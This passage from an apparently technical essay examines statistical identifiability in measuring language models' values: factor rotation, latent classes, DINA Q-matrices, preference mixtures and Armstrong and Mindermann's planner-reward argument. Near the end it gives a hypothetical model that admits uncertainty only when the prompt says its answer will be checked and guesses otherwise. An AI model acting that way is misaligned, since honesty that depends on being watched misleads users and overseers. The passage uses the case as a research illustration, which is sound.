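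The number of factors was also partly a choice. When the eigenvalues are plotted from largest to smallest, the curve bends at the fifth or sixth, and Ye and colleagues kept five factors because those were reliable. They removed about 30 of the 123 values to get clear loadings and reliable factors, so both results are partly due to this selection.

### Are prompted models separate subjects?

The 693 subjects are not independent, because each model appears 21 times and each prompt 33 times. We can write the score of model m under prompt p on any value as

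xₘₚ = aₘ + bₚ + eₘₚ

where a is the model's own tendency, b is the effect of the prompt, and e is whatever is specific to the combination. If e were zero, the 693 subjects could differ in at most 32 + 20 = 52 independent ways.

The prompts also influence which factors appear. Nineteen of the 21 tell the model to act as an assistant that desires something from Schwartz's theory, such as an exciting life or a safe society. Telling a model to desire an exciting life probably raises its scores for adventure and lowers its scores for safety, whichever model it is. A Risk-Taking factor could therefore appear even if all 33 models had identical values without such a prompt. Ye and colleagues argue that the prompts cover the range of values better than ValueLex's sampling settings do, and that public applications often give models roles. These are good reasons to use the prompts when studying what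 models can express, but the resulting factors may not describe how the models differ by default.

Treating the subjects as independent also makes the results look too precise. Ye and colleagues report a reliability of 0.72 for Rationality, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.75. The standard formula gives this interval for 693 independent subjects, but for 33 it would give 0.53 to 0.85, which extends well below the conventional minimum of 0.7.

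Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot behavior, 30 times each. Contreras handled the repeated measurements more cautiously, weighting the answers so that each model counted once. The analysis also found five factors, but different ones: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

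### What the comparison with Schwartz's values tests

Ye and colleagues compared their five factors with Schwartz's values in three ways. One was confirmatory factor analysis, which assigns every value to one factor and sets its other loadings to zero. This sets far more loadings to zero than is needed to fix the axes, so the data can contradict the model. The comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.68 for the five factors, 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad groups of values and 0.23 for the ten separate values. However, the five factors had the worst root mean square error of approximation, an index on which lower is better (0.12, against 0.10 and 0.11).

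Researchers usually want a CFI of at least 0.90, and Contreras describes a similar value, 0.65, as poor. The comparison also gave the five factors an advantage, because Ye and colleagues derived them from half of the same dataset but assigned values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning. The five factors describe these data somewhat better than Schwartz's categories by one measure, but the data don't support the assumption that each value belongs to a single factor.

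In the next test, a linear classifier used models' value scores to predict which of two models was safer. It was right 87% of the time with the five factors, 81% with Schwartz's four groups and 74% with the ten values. Rotated scores predict equally well, so this accuracy can't be used to choose an orientation of the axes, but the classifier's weights depend on the orientation. Ye and colleagues conclude from these weights that Social Responsibility makes models safer (0.81) and Self-Competence makes them less safe (−0.89). If we rotate these two axes by 45 degrees, their sum has a weight of −0.06 and their difference a weight of 1.20. We would then conclude that safety depends on whether a model favors others over itself, and hardly at all on its overall level of the two values.

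The last test does depend on the axes. Ye and colleagues trained a model to bring its value scores close to a target, and they measured the distance by adding up the differences along each axis. A point one unit from the target along a single axis has a total distance of 1, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises the total to about 1.41. Training with the five factors gave slightly better scores than training with Schwartz's ten values, at −1.26 against −1.40 for harmlessness and 2.16 against 2.13 for helpfulness. But the team didn't try other rotations of the five factors, so the result doesn't show that these axes are better than others in the same space.

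Ye and colleagues also take Rationality as a sign that models differ from humans, because its correlation with each of Schwartz's values is below 0.5. But a dimension can correlate weakly with each of several existing dimensions and still be close to a combination of them. If the ten human values were uncorrelated with one another, the reported correlations would imply that the best combination of them correlates at 0.65 with Rationality.

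### Six traits from the records of AI agents

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, studied existing records of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in steps using tools, rather than giving models questionnaires or assigned roles. They collected 345,667 records and analyzed 27,803 of them, from 80 models and 12 kinds of task. A language model labeled the acts in each step, such as planning, reasoning or executing, and a word-counting program measured the agent's language. This produced 318 features.

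After adjusting for the task and for the software that ran the agent, the team kept the 79 features that were stable within tasks, consistent across tasks and different between models. They then averaged each feature over a model's records, so each model counted as one subject.

To choose the number of factors, they used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. This gave two factors for actions and four for language. They rotated both sets with varimax and then named the factors. For actions, a planful agent keeps stating what it will do next, and a deliberate one analyzes what it has observed before acting. For language, a talkative agent writes full sentences, a responsible one writes as if working with the reader ("we", "please"), an energetic one narrates its checks with positive interjections, and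 an absolutist one often uses words such as "never" and "always".

The loadings for actions are far from simple structure, since 15 of the 31 features load at least 0.4 in size on both factors. The table shows four of them in the published orientation and after a 45-degree rotation, with new names for the rotated axes:

| Feature | Planful | Deliberate | Thinking aloud | Planning over analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
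| Share of planning | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Share of reasoning | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| Share of retrieving information | −0.67 | −0.30 | −0.69 | −0.26 |
| Executing late in the run | −0.60 | −0.61 | −0.86 | 0.01 |

Both orientations fit equally well but suggest different conclusions about progress. Zhao and colleagues report that newer models are more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and less deliberate (−0.24). They also report that only planfulness is positively associated with success (0.38, against 0.06 for deliberateness). On the rotated axes, newer models think aloud about as much as older ones (roughly 0.1) but favour planning over analysis more (roughly 0.5). Both thinking aloud (roughly 0.3) and favouring planning over analysis (roughly 0.2) are positively associated with success.

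A simpler explanation for the two factors is that many of the 31 action features measure the same two acts. Ten measure how often planning occurs, either overall, in one part of the run or right after another kind of act, and nine do the same for reasoning. These features would correlate even if planning and reasoning had no deeper cause in common. The labels are also uncertain. A person who labeled 56 steps agreed only weakly with the language model (a kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The model found planning in 22 of these steps, while the person found it in 11.

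Analyzing actions and language separately also rules out any factor that spans both. The published scores suggest that actions and language are related. Across the 78 models listed with scores on all six factors, deliberateness and talkativeness have a correlation of 0.60. Much of this correlation comes from a few older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which score high on both. A joint analysis might have found one trait where Zhao and colleagues report two.

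To test stability, the team left out each kind of task in turn and repeated the analysis from feature selection onwards. They compared loadings using Tucker's congruence, which is 1 for identical patterns; by convention, a value of at least 0.95 indicates the same factor. The two action factors appeared in every run, with a congruence of at least 0.97. The number of language factors was four in half of the runs and between three and six in the others. Without the software engineering tasks, the congruence of the absolutist factor fell to 0.61. The action axes are therefore stable under varimax, but a different rotation rule could produce different axes that are just as stable.

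The factors' weak correlation with self-reports depends less on the choice of rotation than their names do. Zhao and colleagues correlated the six factors with the models' answers to a Big Five personality questionnaire, and the average absolute correlation was 0.11. The reported p-values imply a sample of about 65 models, for which chance alone would produce an average of 0.10. Extraversion correlated at only 0.07 with the energetic factor. Rotation could not change these results much, because if a self-reported trait correlates at 0.11 with each of four uncorrelated factors, no rotation of those factors can produce an axis that correlates with it at more than √(4 × 0.11²) = 0.22. Contreras found a similar gap with a questionnaire written for language models, where self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 with human ratings of the models' behavior.

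### One belief per case

A model with a single latent dimension has no axes to rotate. The only 1 × 1 orthogonal matrices are 1 and −1, so only the scale and sign are free. Smolin and Wilder (2026) fitted a one-dimensional model in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They studied beliefs rather than values, but their method shows how to fix and test a latent variable.

They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts about the same unknown fact, such as whether the patient has the disease. Three prompts asked how likely the fact was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder assume that one number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief,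 lies behind all 16 answers. With u = log(z/(1 − z)), the log-odds of a decision are

α + βu

where α and β differ between prompts. They estimated these parameters by maximum likelihood, averaging over the unknown z.

This equation alone does not fix the scale. If we replace u by cu + d, β by β/c and α by α − βd/c, every decision keeps its probability. Smolin and Wilder exclude a change of sign by requiring every β to be positive. They fix the scale by assuming that a model's stated probability equals z on average.

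The second assumption matters for interpretation. Suppose a model is equally likely to screen or not to screen a patient when z is 0.12. If its stated probabilities are one unit of log-odds higher than its beliefs, its belief at that point is 0.05. The order of the cases and the predicted decisions would be the same.

Smolin and Wilder tested the fitted belief on answers they had held out. They inferred z from the three probability answers to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Adding another latent dimension made almost no difference to the predictions. This supports using one dimension here, but all 16 prompts concern a single fact. Answers about many different values would be less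 likely to share one dimension.

The extra dimension would also have brought back some ambiguity. The stated probability fixes the scale of the first dimension, u₁, but replacing the second dimension, u₂, by u₂ + cu₁ and β₁ by β₁ − cβ₂ leaves β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ unchanged. If the distribution of beliefs is flexible enough and every β₁ stays positive, the data cannot distinguish the two versions.

### The number of dimensions, their space and their names

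These studies support claims about the number of dimensions, the space they span and the named axes to different degrees. The table shows the main choices behind each result:

| Study | Subjects | Dimensions | Basis for the number | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biedma and colleagues | 525 settings of over 30 models | 3 | Eigenvalues | None named |
| Ye and colleagues | 33 models with 21 prompts each | 5 | Eigenvalue plot and reliability | None named |
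| Contreras | 25 models | 5 | Fit, replicability and interpretability | Oblimin, which lets axes correlate |
| Zhao and colleagues | 80 models | 2 for actions, 4 for language | Parallel analysis | Varimax |
| Smolin and Wilder | 500 cases per area for each of nine models | 1 | Assumed, then compared with 2 | None possible |

The number of dimensions doesn't change under rotation, so enough data could in principle reveal it. In practice, the usual rules for choosing the number can give very different results. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors in Contreras's data, but Contreras judged many of them to be minor effects of the method and compared only solutions with five to nine. *From Benchmarks to Skills* reports eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, using the common rule of keeping eigenvalues above 1 and a target of 85% of the variance. It explicitly doesn't claim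 that eight is the only correct number. If a study reports that language models have five values, the number is therefore better read as a choice of how finely to divide them, unless it also appears in new data.

Researchers can check the space by comparing whole solutions by principal angles, which measure how far one space tilts away from another and ignore rotation within each. In the benchmark study, the angles stayed below 14 degrees when a random 30% of the models were left out. Contreras dropped each of 17 developers in turn, and most factors hardly changed, but without OpenAI's four models the congruence of the verbosity factor fell to 0.61. Tests that leave out models give better evidence about other models than Contreras's split-half test, which compared two sets of answers from the same 25 models and found a congruence of at least 0.957 for every factor.

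Even a stable space describes how models differ from one another, and its structure need not hold within each model. Across models, honesty and caution might rise together because some developers train for both, even if making any one model more cautious makes it less honest. In psychometrics, measurement invariance means that people in different groups who have the same latent position also have the same distribution of answers. *Position*, a 2025 paper against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, treats measurement invariance as necessary for comparing groups and reports that it fails between humans and language models on a personality test.

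*GYROval* (2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Questionnaires often include reversed items, so an honest person would agree with "I admit mistakes" and disagree with "I hide mistakes". Scores on the original and reversed items correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in humans but +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Response bias, such as a tendency to agree with everything, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in models and 9% to 16% in humans. A factor analysis of such answers could easily produce an agreeableness dimension that reflects only the tendency to agree with questionnaire items.

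The named axes have the least support. Ye and colleagues and Contreras each report five factors, but their lists differ. The axes can also vary with the method used to analyze the same data. *From Benchmarks to Skills* applied PCA and factor analysis to the same scores, and the congruence between matched dimensions ranged from 0.29 to 0.93. The two methods' rankings of models on these dimensions correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73, so a model's reported strengths depended on the method as well as on its answers.

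## Yes-or-no principles and hidden types of judge

Rotation is possible because a position on a value dimension can be any number, so a weighted sum of two dimensions is also a possible dimension. Researchers can instead assume that a language model either holds a principle or lacks it, or that judges belong to a few hidden types. A judge can't be 0.7 of one type and 0.7 of another, so rotation isn't possible in these statistical models. They have other ambiguities, but researchers can often resolve them by choosing the right questions.

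### Label switching

A latent class model assumes that each subject belongs to one of r types and that, within a type, a subject's answers to different prompts are independent. Suppose half of all language models are candid and admit uncertainty 90% of the time, while the other half are guarded and admit it 10% of the time. EM may label the candid models type 1 in one run and type 2 in the next. The two groups are the same in both runs, so this label switching is harmless.

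Swapping the types' numbers can still cause mistakes in a Bayesian analysis, as Allman and colleagues warn. Bayesian software usually draws many plausible settings and averages them. If the numbering changes halfway through the draws, type 1 will seem to admit uncertainty 50% of the time, although neither type does. Researchers can usually prevent this by numbering the types by a fixed rule, such as from most to least candid.

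### Different types behind the same answers

Two mixtures can also give the same data without being relabelings of each other. Suppose we record two behaviors once for each language model: whether it admits uncertainty and whether it corrects a user's mistake. The table gives three possible populations, with each type's rates for the two behaviors in that order:

| Candid and guarded shares | Rates in the candid type | Rates in the guarded type |
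|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 90% and 90% | 10% and 10% |
| 50% and 50% | 100% and 82% | 0% and 18% |
| 40% and 60% | 99% and 99% | 17% and 17% |

In all three populations, 41% of models show both behaviors, 41% show neither, 9% show only the first, and 9% show only the second. We therefore can't tell from the data whether candid models are a minority, or whether they always admit uncertainty. The mathematician Joseph Kruskal pointed out that data on only two variables never determine a mixture of two or more types. Allman and colleagues trace this to the fact that matrix factorizations aren't unique, which also makes rotation possible.

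A third behavior distinguishes the three populations. Suppose that in the first population, 90% of one type of model and 10% of the other also report their own errors. In the second, no pair of rates for this behavior would give the same correlations with the other two behaviors. In the third, rates of 99% and 17% would match every pairwise correlation, but 39.1% of models would show all three behaviors, compared with 36.5% in the first.

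Kruskal's theorem of 1977 gives a general condition. For each of three behaviors, write a table with one row per type, containing that type's probability of each possible answer. The Kruskal rank I of a table is the largest number such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If every type has a positive share and

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

then the data determine all the shares and probabilities up to the labels. For two types the sum must reach 6. A yes-or-no behavior contributes at most 2, so each behavior must occur at different rates in the two types. If both types corrected users equally often, that behavior would contribute only 1, and we would be back to two informative behaviors.

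Three types need a sum of 8, which three yes-or-no behaviors can't reach. Allman and colleagues solve this by combining behaviors, since two yes-or-no answers together have four possible outcomes. They prove that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no behaviors are enough to identify r types for almost all parameter values. That is three behaviors for two types, five for three or four types, and seven for five to eight. If researchers instead grade each behavior on a four-point scale, three behaviors are enough for up to five types.

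Counting parameters is not a safe substitute for these conditions. A model with three types and four yes-or-no behaviors has 14 parameters, fewer than the 15 independent probabilities in the data. But Leo Goodman showed in 1974 that the distributions this model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so almost every one of them comes from infinitely many parameter settings.

The exceptions allowed by "almost all" also matter. If two types behave identically, shares of 30% and 20% fit the data as well as 10% and 40%. If they behave almost identically, their shares will be very uncertain in a real study. *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (Ouyang and Xu, 2021) credits a 1994 paper with the finding that yes-or-no latent class models are never strictly identifiable. The theorems also assume that the number of types is known and that answers are independent within each type.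 A shared habit, such as preferring answer "A", violates the second assumption, and the software may fit the habit by adding a type that has nothing to do with values.

### Principles that prompts require

Types are easier to interpret if each one is a combination of principles. With three yes-or-no principles there are eight combinations, from none to all three. Psychometricians who diagnose students' skills use a Q-matrix to record which skills each test question requires, and the same table can record which principles a prompt requires:

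| Prompt | Honesty | Harm avoidance | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Give a statistic that nobody has collected | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Explain how to make a poison | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Find a private person's address | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Say whether an untested drug mixture is safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Say whether a named coworker is ill | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. Track an ex-partner's phone | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The DINA model, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate", turns principles into answers. A language model is expected to pass a prompt only if it holds every principle that the prompt requires, and holding other principles doesn't compensate for a missing one. Each prompt j has two error rates. The slipping rate sⱼ is the chance of failing despite holding all the required principles, and the guessing rate gⱼ is the chance of passing without them. Hence

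P(pass prompt j) = 1 − sⱼ with all the required principles, and gⱼ otherwise

The statistical model requires 1 − sⱼ > gⱼ, so the labels "holds honesty" and "lacks honesty" can't be swapped. It also assumes that an AI model's answers are independent given its principles.

The unknowns are the error rates and the shares of the eight combinations, all of which must occur in the population. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, prove that the answers identify them all exactly when the Q-matrix meets three requirements:

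- For every principle, some prompt requires that principle alone.
- At least three prompts require each principle.
- After we set aside one single-principle prompt for each principle, no two principles have identical columns in the rest of the table.

The battery above meets the requirements. Prompts 1 to 3 each require a single principle, and every principle appears three times. In prompts 4 to 6, the columns are all different, with (1, 1, 0) for honesty, (1, 0, 1) for harm avoidance and (0, 1, 1) for privacy. Six is the smallest number of prompts that can meet the requirements for three principles.

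Suppose that every prompt requiring honesty also required harm avoidance, and vice versa. The answers could then show how many models hold both principles, but even with unlimited prompts of this kind, they couldn't show how many of the rest hold only honesty, only harm avoidance or neither.

A battery can also fail when it does contain one prompt for each principle alone. In the table, move the harm avoidance requirement from prompt 6 to prompt 5. Each principle still appears three times, but outside prompts 1 and 2, honesty and harm avoidance now always appear together. Suppose half the models in every group respect privacy, every slipping rate is 20%, and the guessing rates for prompts 3 to 6 are also 20%. Two different populations then give the same probability to every pattern of answers:

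| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither honesty nor harm avoidance | 10% | 10% |
| Honesty only | 30% | 40% |
| Harm avoidance only | 40% | 30% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |
| Guessing rate, prompt 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Guessing rate, prompt 2 | 20% | 32% |

In both populations, 50% of models pass prompt 1 and 56% pass prompt 2. But harm avoidance is the more common principle in population A, and honesty is more common in population B. The pass rate on the honesty prompt can stay the same when a smaller share of models is honest but more pass by luck.

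Gu and Xu show that adding subjects doesn't resolve the non-identifiability. They simulated a ten-prompt test of two principles, in which eight prompts required both principles and the other two required only one. With 100,000 subjects, the best-fitting guessing rates for those two prompts were 0.199 and 0.201. Rates of 0.321 and 0.046, combined with different group proportions, gave the same log-likelihood to four decimal places.

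### When correlated principles help

The exact swap between populations A and B relied on privacy being equally common in every group. Correlations between principles can sometimes make up for missing prompts. Gu and Xu (2018) show this in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* for a test with four prompts, for example two that require only honesty and two that require only harm avoidance. This test breaks the rule of three prompts per principle, but the answers still identify everything unless the two principles are independent.

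Kruskal's theorem helps to explain this. If the principles are independent, the harm-avoidance prompts carry no information about honesty, which leaves only two behaviors to distinguish two types. If the principles are correlated, the harm-avoidance answers act as a third, noisier measure of honesty. Independence is therefore a problem here, although varimax needed independent dimensions to find the right axes. In practice a weak correlation may not be enough. Gu and Xu generated 100 random populations, and even with 100,000 simulated subjects in each, the largest estimation errors came from populations where the principles were nearly independent.

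The Q-matrix may also be wrong, since researchers fill it in by judging what each prompt requires. The 2018 paper proves that, under the DINA model, the same three requirements are enough to identify the Q-matrix from the answers, along with the other unknowns, up to the order of its columns. The recovered columns have no names, so a researcher would still have to read the prompts in a column and decide whether "honesty" describes what they share.

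The result also depends on DINA's strict "and" rule, under which a model that lacks one of two required principles does no better than a model that lacks both. Gu and Xu also study more general models, in which the chance of passing may depend on which of the required principles a subject holds. For these models, the answers identify the Q-matrix and the other unknowns for almost all parameter values if the battery meets two conditions. It must contain two separate sets of prompts, each of which pairs every principle with a different prompt that requires it, and every principle must also be required by at least one prompt outside these sets. Three principles therefore need at least seven prompts, so the six-prompt battery is too short for this guarantee. But no prompt has to require only one principle, which may suit values such as honesty and harm avoidance that are hard to separate in realistic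 situations.

### Hidden types behind pairwise choices

Much of the data on values consists of choices between two responses rather than passes and failures. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses EM to find hidden types among the people who make such choices. Its algorithm trains a separate language model for each type. The E-step calculates the probability that a person belongs to each type, given all of that person's choices. If two types are equally common and a person makes three choices, each with probability 0.8 under the first type and 0.5 under the second, the probability that the person belongs to the first type is 0.512/(0.512 + 0.125), or about 80%. The M-step updates the share of each type and trains each type's model on everyone's choices, weighted by these probabilities.

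Whether the data can reveal the types depends on the questions. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as candor and brevity, and that the chance of choosing one response over another is σ(difference in reward), where σ is the logistic function. Suppose each person chooses once between a candid response and a guarded one that differ only by one unit of candor. If half the people give candor a weight of 2 and half give it −2, the first group chooses the candid response 88% of the time and the second group 12%, which averages to 50%. A population that didn't care about candor would also split evenly. The split stays even however much the two responses differ in candor, because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1.

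The problem also arises with uneven splits. If 60% of people have a weight of 2 and 40% have −2, the group's overall choices are the same as if 20% had a weight of 2 and the other 80% were indifferent. Opposite weights cancel out, so comparisons reveal only the surplus on one side.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses distinguishes a mix of two opposed types from indifferent people. If the third response is halfway between the candid and guarded ones, indifferent people would choose each response a third of the time. The two opposed types would choose the middle response only 24% of the time, because each prefers an extreme. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues to show that one such choice per person identifies the whole distribution of weights, given infinitely many people. The result requires that the features vary freely around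 zero, that the responses people see do not depend on their weights, and that the distribution of weights does not have extremely heavy tails.

Correlations between people's preferences for different options raise a similar problem. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences* describes a proof by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that two-way comparisons can't reveal whether people who like one option also tend to like another, whereas rankings of three options can.

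Other results on binary comparisons seem to conflict because they use different grades of identifiability, a term that *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes is often left undefined in the literature. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that binary comparisons do identify a mixture of exactly two types for almost all parameter values. The exceptions include two equally common types with opposite weights. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that when the set of responses is fixed and each response has its own score, even rankings of three don't strictly identify two types, because some exceptional mixtures always remain. The econometric theorem avoids these exceptions by letting the features of the responses vary continuously.

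Exceptions of this kind may be mathematically rare without being rare in practice. A divisive question could easily split people into two nearly opposite groups. If people's weights vary continuously instead of forming two types, some will probably be nearly opposite, and the cancellation returns.

### How much three options helped

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their theory on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made a single choice among phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Models trained on choices among three phrases predicted the preferences of each opposed personality with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on choices between two phrases. For the remaining personality, accuracy was 63% with three phrases and 65% with two. Models trained with the true types, on more data, reached 71% to 77%.

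The improvement is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small. It could also be explained by the fact that a choice among three phrases contains more information than a choice between two. A better test would compare choices that contain equal amounts of information.

There is another way to identify the types, which is to ask each person many binary questions. Each pair of responses then gives one linear equation for that person's weights:

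weights · (difference in features) = log[p/(1 − p)]

where p is the person's probability of choosing the first response. With ten features, ten sufficiently different pairs are enough if we know each p exactly. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this impractical for people, since realistic reward models have very many features. They did, however, simulate people from four countries who each answered 32 binary questions about politics and society. EM reached an average accuracy of 73.5%, close to the 74.0% of models trained with the true countries. But a single model trained on everyone's choices reached 73.0%, so this test says little about how well EM found the types.

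### What an even split can mean

Before counting types of judge, we need to know whether disagreement comes from types at all. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) allow a judge to prefer response A, prefer response B, or have no preference. They use three numbers to describe a population of judges on a single question. A judge's lean is the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B. M is the average lean, and τ is the variance of the lean across judges, which measures lasting disagreement between them. The third number, α, is the average probability of having no preference.

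If a judge must choose and has no preference, Saravanan and colleagues assume a fair coin toss. The share of choices for A is then (1 + M)/2, which contains neither τ nor α. Their theorem states exactly which values remain possible:

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |M| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − M²

If judges pick A 60% of the time, M is 0.2, so α can be anything from 0 to 0.8 and τ anything from 0 to 0.96. The maximum, α = 0.8, corresponds to the inattentive judge who tossed a coin on four pairs out of five.

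An even split leaves the most room, and the table shows three extreme explanations of it:

| Explanation | Choices for A | Two judges disagree | One judge disagrees with itself | Judges abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type that chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed types with firm preferences | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No judge has a preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

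Anonymous forced choices supply only the first two columns of percentages, which are the same for all three explanations. Asking the same judge twice distinguishes the opposed types from the other two explanations, and allowing abstention does the same for judges without a preference, so both are needed to tell all three apart.

Repeated answers work because they share the judge's lean and nothing else. Write Y = 1 for a choice of A and Y = −1 for B. For a judge with lean m, the average of each answer is m, and the average of the product of two independent answers is m². Averaging over judges gives

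τ = average of Y₁Y₂ − M²

Equivalently, two different judges disagree more often than one judge asked twice, and the gap is τ/2. Suppose different judges disagree 50% of the time, the same judge disagrees with itself 30% of the time, and judges abstain 20% of the time when allowed to. Then τ = 0.4 and α = 0.2, which rules out all three extreme explanations.

These numbers still don't determine the number of types. The population might consist of two equal groups with leans of 0.63 and −0.63. Or 40% of judges might always answer the same way, half of them on each side, while the other 60% have no lean. Four answers from each judge would distinguish these cases, because they give the average of m⁴, which is 0.16 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

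The distinction affects what developers should do with the data. If disagreement is noise, they can average it out. If it comes from lasting types of judge, they might train a different model for each type, and if judges have no preference, they could ask a clearer question. Saravanan and colleagues simulated all three situations with matching forced-choice data. A rule that used only those data did little better than chance at choosing the right action, but it chose reliably when repeats and abstentions were added. The simulated judges followed the assumed model exactly, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't test how real judges behave.

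Averaging doesn't necessarily recover the average values of a mixed population either. Suppose the reward for A exceeds the reward for B by 3 for half the judges and by −1 for the other half, so the average difference is 1. Together they choose A 61% of the time. A model that assumes a single type of judge would infer a difference of only 0.45 from that rate. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous comparisons can't identify the average reward. In one of their examples, a standard training method changed which of two responses it favored when the share of a third response in the comparisons rose from 2% to 4%. They also found that pairs of answers from the same person allow a partial correction.

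Without repeated answers, researchers need an identifying assumption. Liang (2016) assumes in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* that inconsistent choices come from a few preferences carried out imperfectly, and looks for the explanation with the fewest preferences and the fewest unexplained choices. This assumption is reasonable if there are few preferences, but it would make a group with many look simpler than it is.

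### When repeated samples come from the same judge

Asking people the same question repeatedly is expensive, and they may remember their earlier answers. A language model can answer the same question 1,000 times in separate conversations, which is enough to estimate its lean with a standard error of about 0.03. But two samples count as answers from the same judge only if, as Saravanan and colleagues assume, they come from the same probability distribution and are independent given the judge and the question.

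For a language model, this means keeping the weights, system prompt, question and sampling settings the same, and starting a new conversation with a new random seed each time. Small departures can produce types that don't exist:

- If both questions are in one conversation, the model may repeat its first answer for consistency. A group of models that chose at random and then stuck to their choices would look like two firmly opposed types.
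- At a temperature of zero, a model gives its most probable answer every time. Models that would otherwise choose A 51% and 49% of the time would also look firmly opposed.
- If A always comes first, a habit of choosing the first response looks like a lasting preference for A. Randomizing the order turns this habit into noise.

Even with these precautions, τ measures any stable difference between judges, including differences in how they read the question. Saravanan and colleagues caution that τ may not reflect a difference in values.

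The definition of the judge also depends on the question a researcher wants to answer. If the judge is defined as one language model with fixed settings, there is only one judge, so τ is zero and an even split means noise or no preference. If the researcher varies the system prompt, each combination of model and prompt becomes a judge, and τ includes the effects of the prompts. A model might also adopt one of two roles early in each conversation and keep to it, so that separate conversations would be samples from different judges. To test for this, a researcher could generate the start of a conversation once and sample two continuations from it, so that both share the role but neither contains the other's answer.

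Offering a "no preference" option might change how a model makes its other choices. The fair-coin assumption gives a prediction to test. If a model picks A 30% of the time, picks B 20% of the time and abstains otherwise, it should pick A 55% of the time when it has to choose. If it picks A 70% of the time instead, either the coin isn't fair or the option changed the model's behavior. A language model may also abstain because it finds the responses equally good, can't compare them, or has learned to refuse questions on that topic. Offering a separate option for each reason would help to distinguish them.

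## Separating values from the decision rule

For the judge who picks system A 60% of the time, the labels could not separate the judge's standards (μ) from how reliably those standards turn into choices (η, between 0 and 1). If η could also be negative, the labels would not even show which system the judge's standards favor. B's response might be better by the judge's standards on 60% of the pairs (μ = 0.4), while the judge deliberately picks the worse response every time (η = −1).

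A decision rule turns values into choices, as η does here. Every inference from choices to values assumes a decision rule, and an error in the assumed rule can offset an error in the inferred values.

### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred about an agent's values from its behavior when its decision rule is unknown. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π that specifies the agent's action in each situation. They assume that an observer knows the policy π = p(R) perfectly but sees neither p nor R, so watching the agent for longer would add no information.

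*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* introduces a toy agent that presses one of two buttons and changes to the other whenever an outsider presses a third. A language model could behave in a similar way. Suppose it admits uncertainty when the prompt mentions that someone will check the answer, and guesses otherwise. At least five pairs of planner and reward produce this policy:

| Planner | What the reward favors | What a rational planner would do with this reward |
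|---|---|---|
| Rational | Admitting uncertainty when checked, guessing when unchecked | The same as now |
| Anti-rational (picks the worst action) | Guessing when checked, admitting uncertainty when unchecked | The opposite in both situations |
| Indifferent (ignores the reward) | Nothing | Anything |
| Rational when checked, careless when unchecked | Admitting uncertainty | Always admit uncertainty |
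| Rational when unchecked, intimidated when checked | Guessing | Always guess |

The last column matters to a developer who wants to build a better assistant that pursues the same values. Rotating the axes of honesty and harm avoidance also left the data unchanged, but every rotation predicted the same behavior. The pairs in this table agree only until someone improves or replaces the planner, after which their values can lead to opposite actions.

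If we consider only which action a reward favors in each situation, there are four possible rewards and four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to every reward, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. For each reward, 64 of these planners produce the observed policy. If all planners are equally likely in advance, observing the policy does not change the probabilities of the four rewards.

### The argument about simplicity

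Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. Their argument has four premises:

1. An agent's behavior is the output of a planner applied to a reward.
2. Behavior alone excludes no reward, since for any R and π some planner turns R into π.
3. Some pairs that nobody would accept as an account of the agent's values are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
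4. The pair that people would accept is more complex than those.

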